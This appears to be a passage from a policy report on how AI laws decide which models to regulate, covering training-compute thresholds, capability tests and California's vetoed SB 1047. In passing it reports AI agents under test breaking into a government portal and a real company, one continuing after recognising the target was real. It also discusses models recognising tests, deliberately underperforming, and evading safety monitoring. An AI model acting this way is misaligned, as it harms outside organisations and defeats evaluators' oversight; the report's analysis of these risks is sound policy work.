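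Hacking tests have a better record. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. A threshold based on exploiting flaws would have caught that jump, while one based on finding them might not have, although most people would call both "hacking ability". The incidents of July 2026 then confirmed that models that do well on such tests can get into real companies' systems. However, the tests could not predict that an agent looking up medicine spending would break into a government portal.

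A model can also cross an early-warning threshold without being likely to cause a catastrophe, because such thresholds are meant to be reached before the danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

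Developers' own judgements deserve some caution. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. The argument relied partly on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone.

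### Missed abilities and recognised tests

A successful test run proves that a model can do something, but a model may fail only because the evaluators used the wrong scaffold. Regulators can allow for this by setting thresholds below the capability level they fear, though the rule then covers more models that aren't dangerous.

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its own risk assessment, along with the possibility that its models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. The problem is probably worse for propensity than for capability, because a model that suspects a test can easily refrain from breaking in, but to hide an ability it has to fail on purpose and do so plausibly. Boddy and Joseph argue that methods that read a model's activations are harder to fool than methods that watch its outputs. In Anthropic's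 hacking tests, models made the reverse mistake and treated real companies as part of a simulation, so behaviour in a test can look better or worse than behaviour outside it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan make a more basic objection, that the nature of the dangerous properties is "murky and contested". These properties are likely to emerge in training, when a model's abilities are hardest to establish and may not yet be settled. They think it unwise to make a law's coverage depend on questions the law is supposed to help answer. Their argument is persuasive for deception, where researchers still dispute what experiments show about ordinary behaviour. It is less persuasive for hacking, because they were writing in July 2025, a year before agents under test broke into real companies.

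### The incentive not to investigate

Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that triggers based on dangerous properties would give developers "perverse incentives" to avoid investigating or disclosing them. The incentive is not overwhelming, since OpenAI and Anthropic have so far both announced reaching thresholds in their own frameworks. But those frameworks are voluntary, and the companies decide what happens when they reach a threshold. Even so, there are signs of pressure on how companies word their findings. Brinsa reports that METR suggested Anthropic would have told readers more in August if it had described its acceleration as roughly two rather than less than two.

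Whether a developer has a financial reason to test its model depends on how the statute treats untested models. Let *D* be the cost of the duties above the threshold, *c* the cost of a proper test and *p* the developer's estimate of the chance that its model is above the threshold. If only a test result can trigger the duties, testing costs *c* + *pD* on average and not testing costs nothing, so a developer that cares only about money won't test. If the law instead treats every untested model as above the threshold, not testing costs *D*, and testing is cheaper whenever *c* < (1 − *p*)*D*. For example, if the duties cost $10 million, a test costs $1 million and the chance of crossing the threshold is 30%, testing costs $4 million on average, compared with $10 million for not testing.

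A developer can still test badly under the presumption, since a weak scaffold costs less and can produce a reassuring result. Outside evaluators reduce that risk if they see enough of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. A legislator deciding whether to believe METR's conclusion therefore could not read the evidence that METR's staff had read.

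A presumption about untested models also needs a limit, or it would cover even student projects. The law has to determine which developers must test from something known before testing, such as their spending or training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan's entity-based trigger could do this, and the capability finding would then determine only the heavier duties.

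## Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Legislators in Europe and the United States chose training compute to decide which developers must test their models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic additions and multiplications. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report on models above 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but American legislators have continued to use its threshold.

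### Why lawmakers count operations

When both thresholds were new, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) set out the reasons for using training compute as a stand-in for capability. The main reason was scaling laws, which showed that models trained with more compute were better at predicting text. Models that predicted text better also tended to do better at practical tasks, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or it goes wrong. Each of these links is loose, so Heim and Koessler called compute "a very crude proxy for risk" even while defending its use.

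The practical advantages of using training compute were stronger. Developers pay for compute and plan it carefully, so they know roughly how much a run will use before it starts. A law can therefore impose duties before the model exists. In Case C, for example, such a law could have required the developer to secure the test environment before the agent first ran.

Outsiders can check the total too. Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for training at the time, performs about 1.9×10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10²⁵ operations would occupy about a thousand chips for a year. A cloud provider would notice use on this scale without looking at the customer's code or data.

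Compute also tracks cost. At 2024 rental prices, renting the chips for a training run of 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million, and for 10²⁶ about $70 million, excluding staff and experiments. Thresholds at these levels therefore exempted students and most start-ups. Compute is also hard to game, because a developer that uses less of it without improving its methods gets a worse model. Benchmark scores are easier to game, since a developer can lower one without making the model much weaker.

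### From parameters and tokens to a total

A standard estimate for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *C* is the training compute, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it trains on. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training software works out how to correct it. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and for them *N* counts only the active ones.

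Training a model with 5×10¹¹ active parameters on 2×10¹³ tokens would take 6 × (5×10¹¹) × (2×10¹³) = 6×10²⁵ operations. That is six times the EU threshold but 60% of the American one. With twice as many tokens, the model would exceed both.

The estimate covers only pretraining. Heim and Koessler thought the law should too, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. The largest addition they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was about 14%, which would raise the example only to 6.8×10²⁵. But *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that developers have been putting far more resources into reinforcement learning and other later stages since late 2024. A law that counted only pretraining would now miss a growing part of what makes models capable.

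### Two kinds of error

Suppose there are 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. A compute line covers 20 of them, including 6 of the dangerous ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Not covered | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The rule is overbroad because 14 of the 20 models it covers (70%) are harmless, and underinclusive because it misses 4 of the 10 dangerous ones. It still does better than chance, since it catches 6 dangerous models and 20 models picked at random would include only 2 on average. A critic of the law would quote the 70%, and a defender could correctly reply that the law does not cover 76 of the 90 harmless models.

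The cost of covering harmless models depends on what the law requires. If developers only have to file a form that costs $10,000 to prepare, the law wastes $140,000 on the harmless models. If they have to install safeguards that cost $10 million, it wastes $140 million. A lighter duty reduces this waste, but the law still misses the four dangerous models.

Nobody can fill in this table for real models, because experts disagree about which ones are dangerous. But there is evidence about how many models the compute thresholds will cover, and about some very capable models that the US threshold probably misses.

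### How many models will cross the lines

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of released models above each compute threshold. They assumed that the compute available for AI would grow about fourfold a year and that developers would use 30% to 40% of it to train models for release. They also assumed that developers would keep dividing that training compute between large and small models as they had from 2017 to 2023.

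| Line | April 2025 | End of 2028 (median) | End of 2028 (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The number of models the law will cover may differ from these figures. Some of the models will be available only in countries such as China, and it is unclear whether image and video generators count as general-purpose under the AI Act. But the Act can also apply to companies that modify someone else's model, which Kumar and Manning did not count. The EU can also raise or lower its threshold.

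GPT-4o is better evidence of overbreadth than the number of covered models, since all of those models could be dangerous. Kumar and Manning give its training compute as 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP, almost four times the EU's threshold, and it was the largest 2024 model in their database. By late 2026 it was far behind the best models that anyone could download, but a company that released a model of the same size and quality today would still have to notify the European Commission.

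Epoch AI, which has made similar projections, concludes that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. Kumar and Manning considered a threshold that rises automatically, covering only models trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. But it would stop applying to a model because a rival had trained a bigger one, which doesn't make the first model any safer. Developers would also need to know the size of their rivals' largest runs, which companies rarely publish.

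### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

In a rare disclosure on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had been trained with under 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning and other post-training (backslashN, 2026).

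The statement covers only "most" of the models released in 2026, so one or more of that year's Claude models may have used over 10²⁶, and it doesn't cover unreleased models. In a reply to backslashN, the forum user Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below the line, and says the statement is consistent with the larger Mythos and Fable models being above it. If his guess is right, Claude Opus 4.7 was below the line, even though it attacked a real company during Anthropic's hacking tests and continued after recognising that the target was real. That would be a clear case of underinclusiveness, but it depends on an outsider's guess, and Nesov had previously estimated the training compute of the Opus 4 models at about 3×10²⁶, which is above the line.

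The legal consequences also have to be inferred. A rule that applied only to models above 10²⁶ operations would presumably not cover most of Anthropic's 2026 releases, but Anthropic could still be covered if the law applied to any company that had trained at least one model above that threshold. Most of the models are probably above the EU's threshold, though perhaps not all, because many used "considerably less" than 10²⁶ operations. A court might also calculate a higher total than Anthropic did if the statute counted computation that Anthropic's engineers left out.

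The disclosure also weakens part of Kumar and Manning's forecast. If other developers have been getting similar results from smaller training runs, fewer than 81 models may be above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. In that case, the American threshold will be less overbroad and more underinclusive than they expected.

### A fixed line while methods improve

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so that developers can reach the same capability with a sixth of the compute. If a capability needs *C*₀ operations today, then after *t* years it needs

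$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{6^{t}}$$

A capability that needed 10²⁶ operations would need about 1.7×10²⁵ after one year and 2.8×10²⁴ after two. The compute needed would fall below the EU's threshold after about 15 months.

Chips are getting cheaper as well. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. Combined with the sixfold gain, this would cut the cost of a given capability by a factor of about eight each year. The cost would fall from their figure of $70 million to about $8 million after one year and $1 million after two, which many start-ups could afford.

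This arithmetic probably exaggerates how quickly small developers catch up. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new techniques help large training runs much more than small ones. A technique that saves three-quarters of the compute in a run of 10²⁵ operations might save almost nothing in a run of 10²⁰. Companies also keep some of their methods secret.

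A legislature could respond by lowering the compute threshold sixfold every year, but it would soon be regulating university laboratories. Heim and Koessler point out reasons to raise it too. Regulators may learn that models of a certain size pose little risk, or society may get better at defending itself. By 2028, for instance, software companies may have fixed most of the flaws that a 2026 model could exploit. A regulator might then sensibly raise the threshold for hacking and lower it for biology, where defences improve more slowly, but that would require separate thresholds.

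### Capability gained after training

Even if algorithms stopped improving, a model could become more dangerous without further training. Goemans and colleagues call such improvements "non-model gains" and describe three main kinds.

Inference gain comes from letting a model use more compute when it answers. Goemans and colleagues cite a technique that brought Qwen3-4B, a very small open-weight model, level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. In another example, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, which was generally the better model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents can also solve harder tasks when the limit on their compute is raised.

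The computation a model uses to produce tokens while working on a task does not count as training compute. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter, so if the model in the earlier example wrote a billion tokens while looking for a way into a bank's network, it would use about 10²¹ operations. Its training used 60,000 times as many, so even if the law counted both, a user could pay for a very long search and barely change the total.

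Systems gain comes from the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser, a debugger and other tools, and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software flaw. Once someone publishes the design of a good scaffold, anyone can copy it. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining, including fine-tuning and scaffolds, can raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations would perform like one trained with 2×10²⁶ without those improvements.

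Asset gain comes from giving a model something its developer didn't have, such as classified data on enhanced pathogens or a government's collection of undisclosed software flaws. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would. Few people hold such assets, so this gain matters mostly for governments and their contractors. It is also the hardest of the three gains for a developer to test, because the developer can't obtain the assets.

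Goemans and colleagues emphasise that non-model gains also weaken capability tests, because a developer can't try every scaffold before release. But a developer can test a model with a good scaffold and a generous compute budget, and repeat the test when better scaffolds appear. A model's training compute stays the same whatever its users attach to it. If the agent in Case B was harmless until the retailer connected it to the internet and gave it the company's passwords, a training-compute threshold could not have detected the change.

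### What counts as training

The AI Act's explanatory preamble gives some guidance on what compute to count. Recital 111 includes compute used for all activities meant to improve a model "prior to deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". This is broader than Heim and Koessler wanted and fits current practice better, but it leads to some odd results.

Synthetic data is text that one model writes for another to learn from. Suppose a developer uses a model with 5×10¹¹ active parameters to write 10¹³ tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 10²⁵ operations. Training a small model with 2×10¹⁰ parameters on those tokens takes only another 1.2×10²⁴. The EU's method counts both, so the small model's total is 1.12×10²⁵, just above the 10²⁵ threshold, and nearly 90% of that comes from generating the data.

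If the developer trains five small models on the same text, it is unclear whether to count the full 10²⁵ toward each model or only a fifth of it. Counting the full amount puts all five above the threshold, while counting a fifth gives each a total of 3.2×10²⁴, which is below it. A developer that bought the text from another company might not know how much compute went into it. It is also unclear whether to include the compute that trained the larger model, although the smaller ones benefit from it.

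A simpler problem is whether to count work discarded when a training run is restarted. Suppose a run goes wrong at 4×10²⁵ operations, so the engineers return to a copy saved at 3×10²⁵ and continue until the operations that produced the final model total 9.5×10²⁵. The chips have performed 1.05×10²⁶ operations, but 10²⁵ of them contributed nothing to that model. Under scaling laws, only the operations that contributed would count, which puts the model below the American threshold, but the total in the cloud provider's records is above it. A statute could settle this in one sentence. Excluding the abandoned work would track capability better but be harder to check.

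Continual learning would be harder to deal with. A model that kept learning after release could cross the threshold months later, while serving customers. Recital 111 might not count that learning, because it happens after deployment. If a thousand customers each trained their own copy with another 10²² operations, the additions would total 10²⁵, but no single copy would have changed much. This is mostly a future problem. Goemans and colleagues say current language models are largely static because learning new tasks tends to make them worse at old ones.

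These puzzles affect only models near a threshold. Heim and Koessler thought the exact method of measurement wasn't critical, because the compute in the largest runs was then growing about fourfold a year and frontier models would soon be far above any threshold. Anthropic's disclosure weakens that argument. If several frontier models are just below 10²⁶, the rule on synthetic data could determine whether the law applies to them.

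### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler answer most of these objections by arguing that regulators should use compute only to decide which models deserve a closer look. Developers of models above the threshold would notify the regulator, assess the risks and test their models. The results would determine which safeguards they needed, and regulators could lift any precautions that proved unnecessary. Other laws work this way, such as the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose.

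The AI Act mostly follows this pattern. A provider whose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute has to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. But the provider can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it.

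In the example of 100 models, a perfect capability test would release the 14 harmless models above the line from any further duties, so the only remaining overbreadth would be the cost of testing them. It would still miss the four dangerous models below the line, because nobody has to test them. A first filter should therefore be set low. Suppose a lower line covers 40 models, including 9 of the 10 dangerous ones. If each test costs $1 million, the law would require another $20 million of testing, which would find three more dangerous models at about $7 million each. That seems cheap if the models could cause an epidemic, but expensive if they could only increase spam.

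The filter argument therefore supports the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ better than the American threshold of 10²⁶. The EU's threshold covers many unremarkable models, but tests can then exempt them. The Commission can also designate some of the smaller capable models that the threshold misses, though it would have to find them first. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the American threshold would miss some of the models that most need testing.

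### Pretraining loss and benchmark indices

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring how well a model predicts text instead of how much compute went into it. This is measured by pretraining loss or, in another form, perplexity. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of four. Better models have lower perplexity. Under his proposal, developers would agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a certain milestone.

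Loss has a clear advantage over compute because it improves when algorithms do, so a more efficient developer doesn't escape the limit by using less compute. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers loss "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

Its main weakness is that it ignores reinforcement learning. Kaplan's reply to Pachocki compares several models' loss with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures for four OpenAI models:

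| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that a low loss shows a model is at least fairly capable, but that a higher loss doesn't rule this out. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that a limit on pretraining would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

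A legislature would also have to standardise the measurement. OpenAI and Anthropic each calculate loss on their own data and in their own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of their curves but not the heights. A regulator could require every developer to measure loss on the same secret text, but developers that wanted to stay within the limit would then have a reason to avoid training on similar text.

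Benchmark indices do capture the effects of reinforcement learning. Ho and colleagues combine many tests into one scale by estimating each model's capability and each test's difficulty together, so they can compare models that never took the same tests. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index started rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models.

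But nobody can measure a model's index score before the model exists, so a law that relied on the score could not impose duties before training. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI puts Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with an interval from about 152 to 158, so it would be unclear whether the model had crossed a legal threshold of 155. And a general index counts many harmless abilities, so a model might score highly because it is excellent at mathematics, even if it can't hack into anything. An index therefore seems more useful for deciding which models need specific tests for hacking or biology than for deciding which need safeguards.

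Kaplan doesn't want to rely on any single number. According to Faisal, the proposal would supplement an index with checks on a model's ability to evade safety monitoring and an estimate of how much AI itself contributes to the pace of AI research. Most of this evidence would come after training, and outside auditors would work inside the companies to verify the results.

For duties that have to start earlier, a company's total spending may now be a better guide than the size of any one training run. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $10 billion would pay for about 140 training runs of 10²⁶ operations. Much of the money goes to serving customers, so the total doesn't measure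 research spending. Even so, an entity-based trigger would very likely have covered Anthropic, whether its models were above or below the compute threshold.

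## California's SB 1047 and its veto

In 2024 California nearly made 10²⁶ operations a legal threshold. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February, and both houses had passed it by 29 August. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September but signed a narrower law, SB 53, a year later.

### What the final bill required

The version of the bill that the California Legislature passed applied to "covered models", defined as those trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million based on average cloud prices when training began. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million, so the effective threshold was about 1.4×10²⁶ operations. If the number of operations a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, that threshold would have risen to nearly 3×10²⁶ by late 2026 without any amendment. A state agency could have changed the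 compute figure from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million figure.

A company that fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new one if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The original developer's duties extended to "derivatives", which included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. An agent built from a covered model and a scaffold was therefore a derivative. A fine-tuned copy, however, counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. The literal text thus excluded a copy whose safeguards someone had removed for a few dollars. This was probably a drafting error, since the June version had no such condition.

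The duties were meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human supervision, if its actions would be a crime if a human did them. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

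- Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety plan that described its testing procedure.
- Before releasing the model, or using it internally for anything except training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep records of the tests and add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not go ahead.
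- From 2026 the developer also had to hire an independent auditor every year. It had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

The Attorney General could sue for damages, court orders and civil penalties. The penalty for a first violation could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or $10 million if the compute cost $100 million. For later violations, the limit was 30%. But these penalties applied only if a violation had caused injury, damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The developer's central duty was to take reasonable care, which a court could judge partly by comparing its safety plan with those of its competitors. SB 1047 used compute to decide which models it covered, but liability for a catastrophe depended largely on whether the developer had been careless.

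### Two corrections that legislators removed

The April 2024 version of the bill had no cost condition. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as well as models trained with less compute if that compute was still enough that they could reasonably match such a model trained in 2024 on common benchmarks. It also offered a "limited duty exemption" to developers who could reasonably rule out dangerous capabilities. The benchmark test made the bill less underinclusive and the exemption made it less overbroad, but both had been removed by the end of June.

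The benchmark test would have covered more models over time, as better algorithms let developers match the 2024 standard with less compute. The $100 million condition would have narrowed the bill's coverage. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that legislators added it because cheaper computing would otherwise have brought smaller companies under the bill.

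The California Chamber of Commerce criticized the exemption as a catch-22, because developers had to test a model to qualify but could not train it until they had qualified. This was a misreading, at least of the early text. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a developer that could not rule out dangers beforehand could train the model under safeguards, test it, and then try again to qualify. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) nonetheless quoted the complaint when it proposed removing the exemption. It added that a bill premised on the danger of large models should not fully exempt some of them.

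The same committee found a flaw in earlier drafts that mattered for agents. Those drafts covered a harm only if it would have been significantly more difficult to cause without the model. The committee pointed out that this test might exclude a stabbing spree by an autonomous robot, because the robot's maker could just as easily have used a knife. The drafters had apparently assumed a person who wanted to do harm and needed help. The committee replaced the test with the exception for public information.

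Wiener amended the bill again in August. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary from one of the bill's sponsors, lists the main changes. Developers now had to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" of safety, and they no longer had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. The amendments also removed a planned new regulator and allowed civil penalties for developers only after harm or an imminent threat. Brookings says that Anthropic requested the change to penalties and that it significantly weakened the bill. A developer that skipped its tests might then have faced no penalty until a disaster was close, although a main reason for a capability-based trigger is to act earlier than that.

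### Newsom's two objections

Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe and that developers needed safety protocols. But he objected to the bill's trigger on two grounds.

Newsom's first objection was that the bill was underinclusive. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than those it covered, so the public could get a false sense of security. His second objection was mainly that the bill was overbroad. He argued that it ignored whether anyone used a system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and so applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system.

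Four examples show how hard it is to meet both objections:

| System | SB 1047 | A rule for high-risk uses |
|---|---|---|
| Large model that answers customers' emails | Covered | Not covered |
| Small model that helps run an electrical grid | Not covered | Covered |
| Small model that can design pathogens, before anyone misuses it | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Large model under test, as in Case C | Covered | Probably not covered |

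Lowering the compute threshold would cover the two small models but also bring in many more harmless ones. A law that covered any system either large or in high-risk use would still miss the pathogen model and still cover the one answering emails. A law that required both conditions would cover none of the four.

A low compute threshold followed by capability tests would do better than the bill's threshold. It could catch a small model that can design pathogens and exempt large models that prove harmless. But it would still cover a model used to answer emails if that model could also design pathogens, and Newsom might still have objected. His objection that the bill missed dangerous small models would then conflict with his objection that it covered low-risk uses, unless using a model for email makes it safe. It doesn't if other customers can ask the same model for something else.

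### What supporters said in reply

Mowshowitz replied that the bill "does not restrict functions at all". He argued that it set a safety standard for releasing a model, and that once the developer had met it, businesses could use the model for whatever they liked. The bill's text mostly supports this, since it placed no duties on a company for using a covered model to answer emails. However, a model that posed an unreasonable risk would have been unavailable for basic functions too.

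Mowshowitz also warned that rules for particular uses would burden ordinary functions far more. He quoted Dean Ball on an example from Newsom's own administration, which already required companies seeking state contracts to document all their uses of generative AI.

Supporters doubted that Newsom meant the first objection. He had earlier worried about the bill's "chilling effect", and Mowshowitz thought Newsom would have been even less likely to sign a bill that covered small models. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the U.S. House, thanked him for helping small entrepreneurs and academics, although his message had criticised the bill for leaving small models alone. Whether the objection is right depends on whether small models become dangerous, not on Newsom's motives.

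### Open weights and other people's crimes

Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. The prominent Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, whose start-up had raised $230 million, also opposed it. According to Fortune (2024), Newsom proposed that she lead a group to devise new safeguards after the veto.

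Li argued that the shutdown duty would destroy open-source AI because a developer cannot switch off a model that other people have downloaded. The final text addressed this objection by limiting the duty to models and derivatives that the developer controlled. Brookings considers her claim less clearly wrong when applied to the June version, which required a shutdown capability for "a covered model" without that limit.

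Open-weight developers still had reason to worry about the duty of reasonable care. Brookings reports that a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore have decided that releasing a dangerous model's weights was itself careless. Negligence law already created some of that risk, but SB 1047 would have added audits and a public enforcer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety after others had fine-tuned it with almost a third of its original training compute.

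The Chamber of Commerce wanted "the user who intended to do harm" to be liable. That rule would work in Cases A and D if investigators could identify the user, but in Cases B and C no user intended harm.

The final bill also did not hold developers liable for everything that others did with their models. In Calvin's example, an attacker turns a safe model into a dangerous one but could have built the dangerous one just as easily from scratch. The original developer would not be liable, because its model had not materially enabled the harm.

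### The trigger and OpenAI's o1 models

OpenAI's release of o1-mini and a preview version of o1 on 12 September 2024, 17 days before Newsom's veto, tested the trigger. Both models reason at length before they answer. OpenAI (2024) described o1-mini as a smaller model trained with the same reinforcement learning as o1. On a high-school mathematics competition, o1-mini scored 70%, compared with 74.4% for o1 and 44.6% for the preview. Epoch AI's *o1-mini* ranks that model first among the 71 models tracked at the time, and Epoch AI's *o1-preview* ranks the preview second, one point behind.

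Ball and Ramakrishnan say SB 1047 "almost certainly" would not have covered o1-mini, while people disagree about o1. They cite a Microsoft paper that suggests o1-mini had about 100 billion parameters and o1-preview about 300 billion, but warn that these figures could be wrong. If both models trained on 13 trillion tokens, the leaked figure for GPT-4 that the Assembly committee quoted, the formula *C* ≈ 6*ND* gives about 7.8×10²⁴ operations for o1-mini and 2.3×10²⁵ for o1-preview. If later training made up 20% of the total, the high end of the range that Ball and Ramakrishnan report, the totals would be about 10²⁵ and 3×10²⁵. To cross the bill's threshold, o1-mini would have needed about 12 times as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

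The trigger also did not count the compute these models use while reasoning, which accounts for much of their ability. The agency could have lowered the compute figure in 2027, but the $100 million condition would still have excluded a model as cheap to train as o1-mini probably was.

Still, o1-mini was not dangerous in the bill's sense. It solved 28.7% of high-school-level hacking exercises, compared with 43% for the larger preview model, and such exercises are far easier than carrying out a cyberattack that causes $500 million in damage. Newsom was right that a smaller, specialised model could match a larger one in some fields, but o1-mini was worse at hacking. The example shows that training compute was becoming a poorer guide to general ability, but not that SB 1047 would have missed a catastrophic risk.

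The benchmark test in the April version of the bill might have covered o1-mini, but it would have been hard to apply because it required a comparison with a model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024. The Assembly committee estimated that the most advanced models in June 2024 had used about a tenth of that amount.

Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's 2026 models is stronger evidence against the compute trigger. SB 1047 fixed the threshold at 10²⁶ operations until the end of 2026, so it would not have covered most of the Claude models released that year. Newsom had worried about small, specialised models, but these were general-purpose models from one of the largest developers.

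### Guessing at the effects of a vetoed bill

No developer had to comply with SB 1047, so there is no record of what compliance cost or whether it prevented any harm. Leicht, in *A Moving Target*, thinks it would have been hard to classify the frontier models of 2025 using the bill's compute threshold. That criticism of the threshold is fair, but little of it applies to direct capability tests, which the final bill used only after compute had determined which models it covered.

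It is also unclear how much difference the bill would have made in the 2026 incidents. After discovering the Medicare breach, OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia. SB 1047 would have required it to notify California's Attorney General within 72 hours, but only if the model was above the bill's threshold and the incident "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm. A break-in that exposed no medical records might not have qualified.

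Share prices offer a little evidence of how burdensome investors expected the bill to be. Mowshowitz found no substantial movement in the large technology companies' shares on 17 September 2024, when the bill's chances on a prediction market fell from 46% to 20%, or on the first trading day after the veto. Investors apparently didn't expect the bill to matter much to companies such as Nvidia and Google, but this doesn't show what it would have cost start-ups, which opponents said they were trying to protect.

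## The laws and bills that followed SB 1047

SB 1047 would have covered companies based only on the models they trained. Its California successor, SB 53, and the federal FRONTIER Act both keep the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but also consider the developer's size, so that the largest companies have the heaviest duties.

### Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test

Ball and Ramakrishnan go further, proposing to make the developer's size the main trigger. They published the proposal in July 2025, after Ball had joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one.

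The entity-based trigger also has an intent-based element, because research counts only if it has the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing a model that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, with adaptability or reasoning comparable to a typical person's. A company that spent $2 billion on face recognition would not be covered. The aim is easy to prove, because AI companies tell their investors what they are trying to build.

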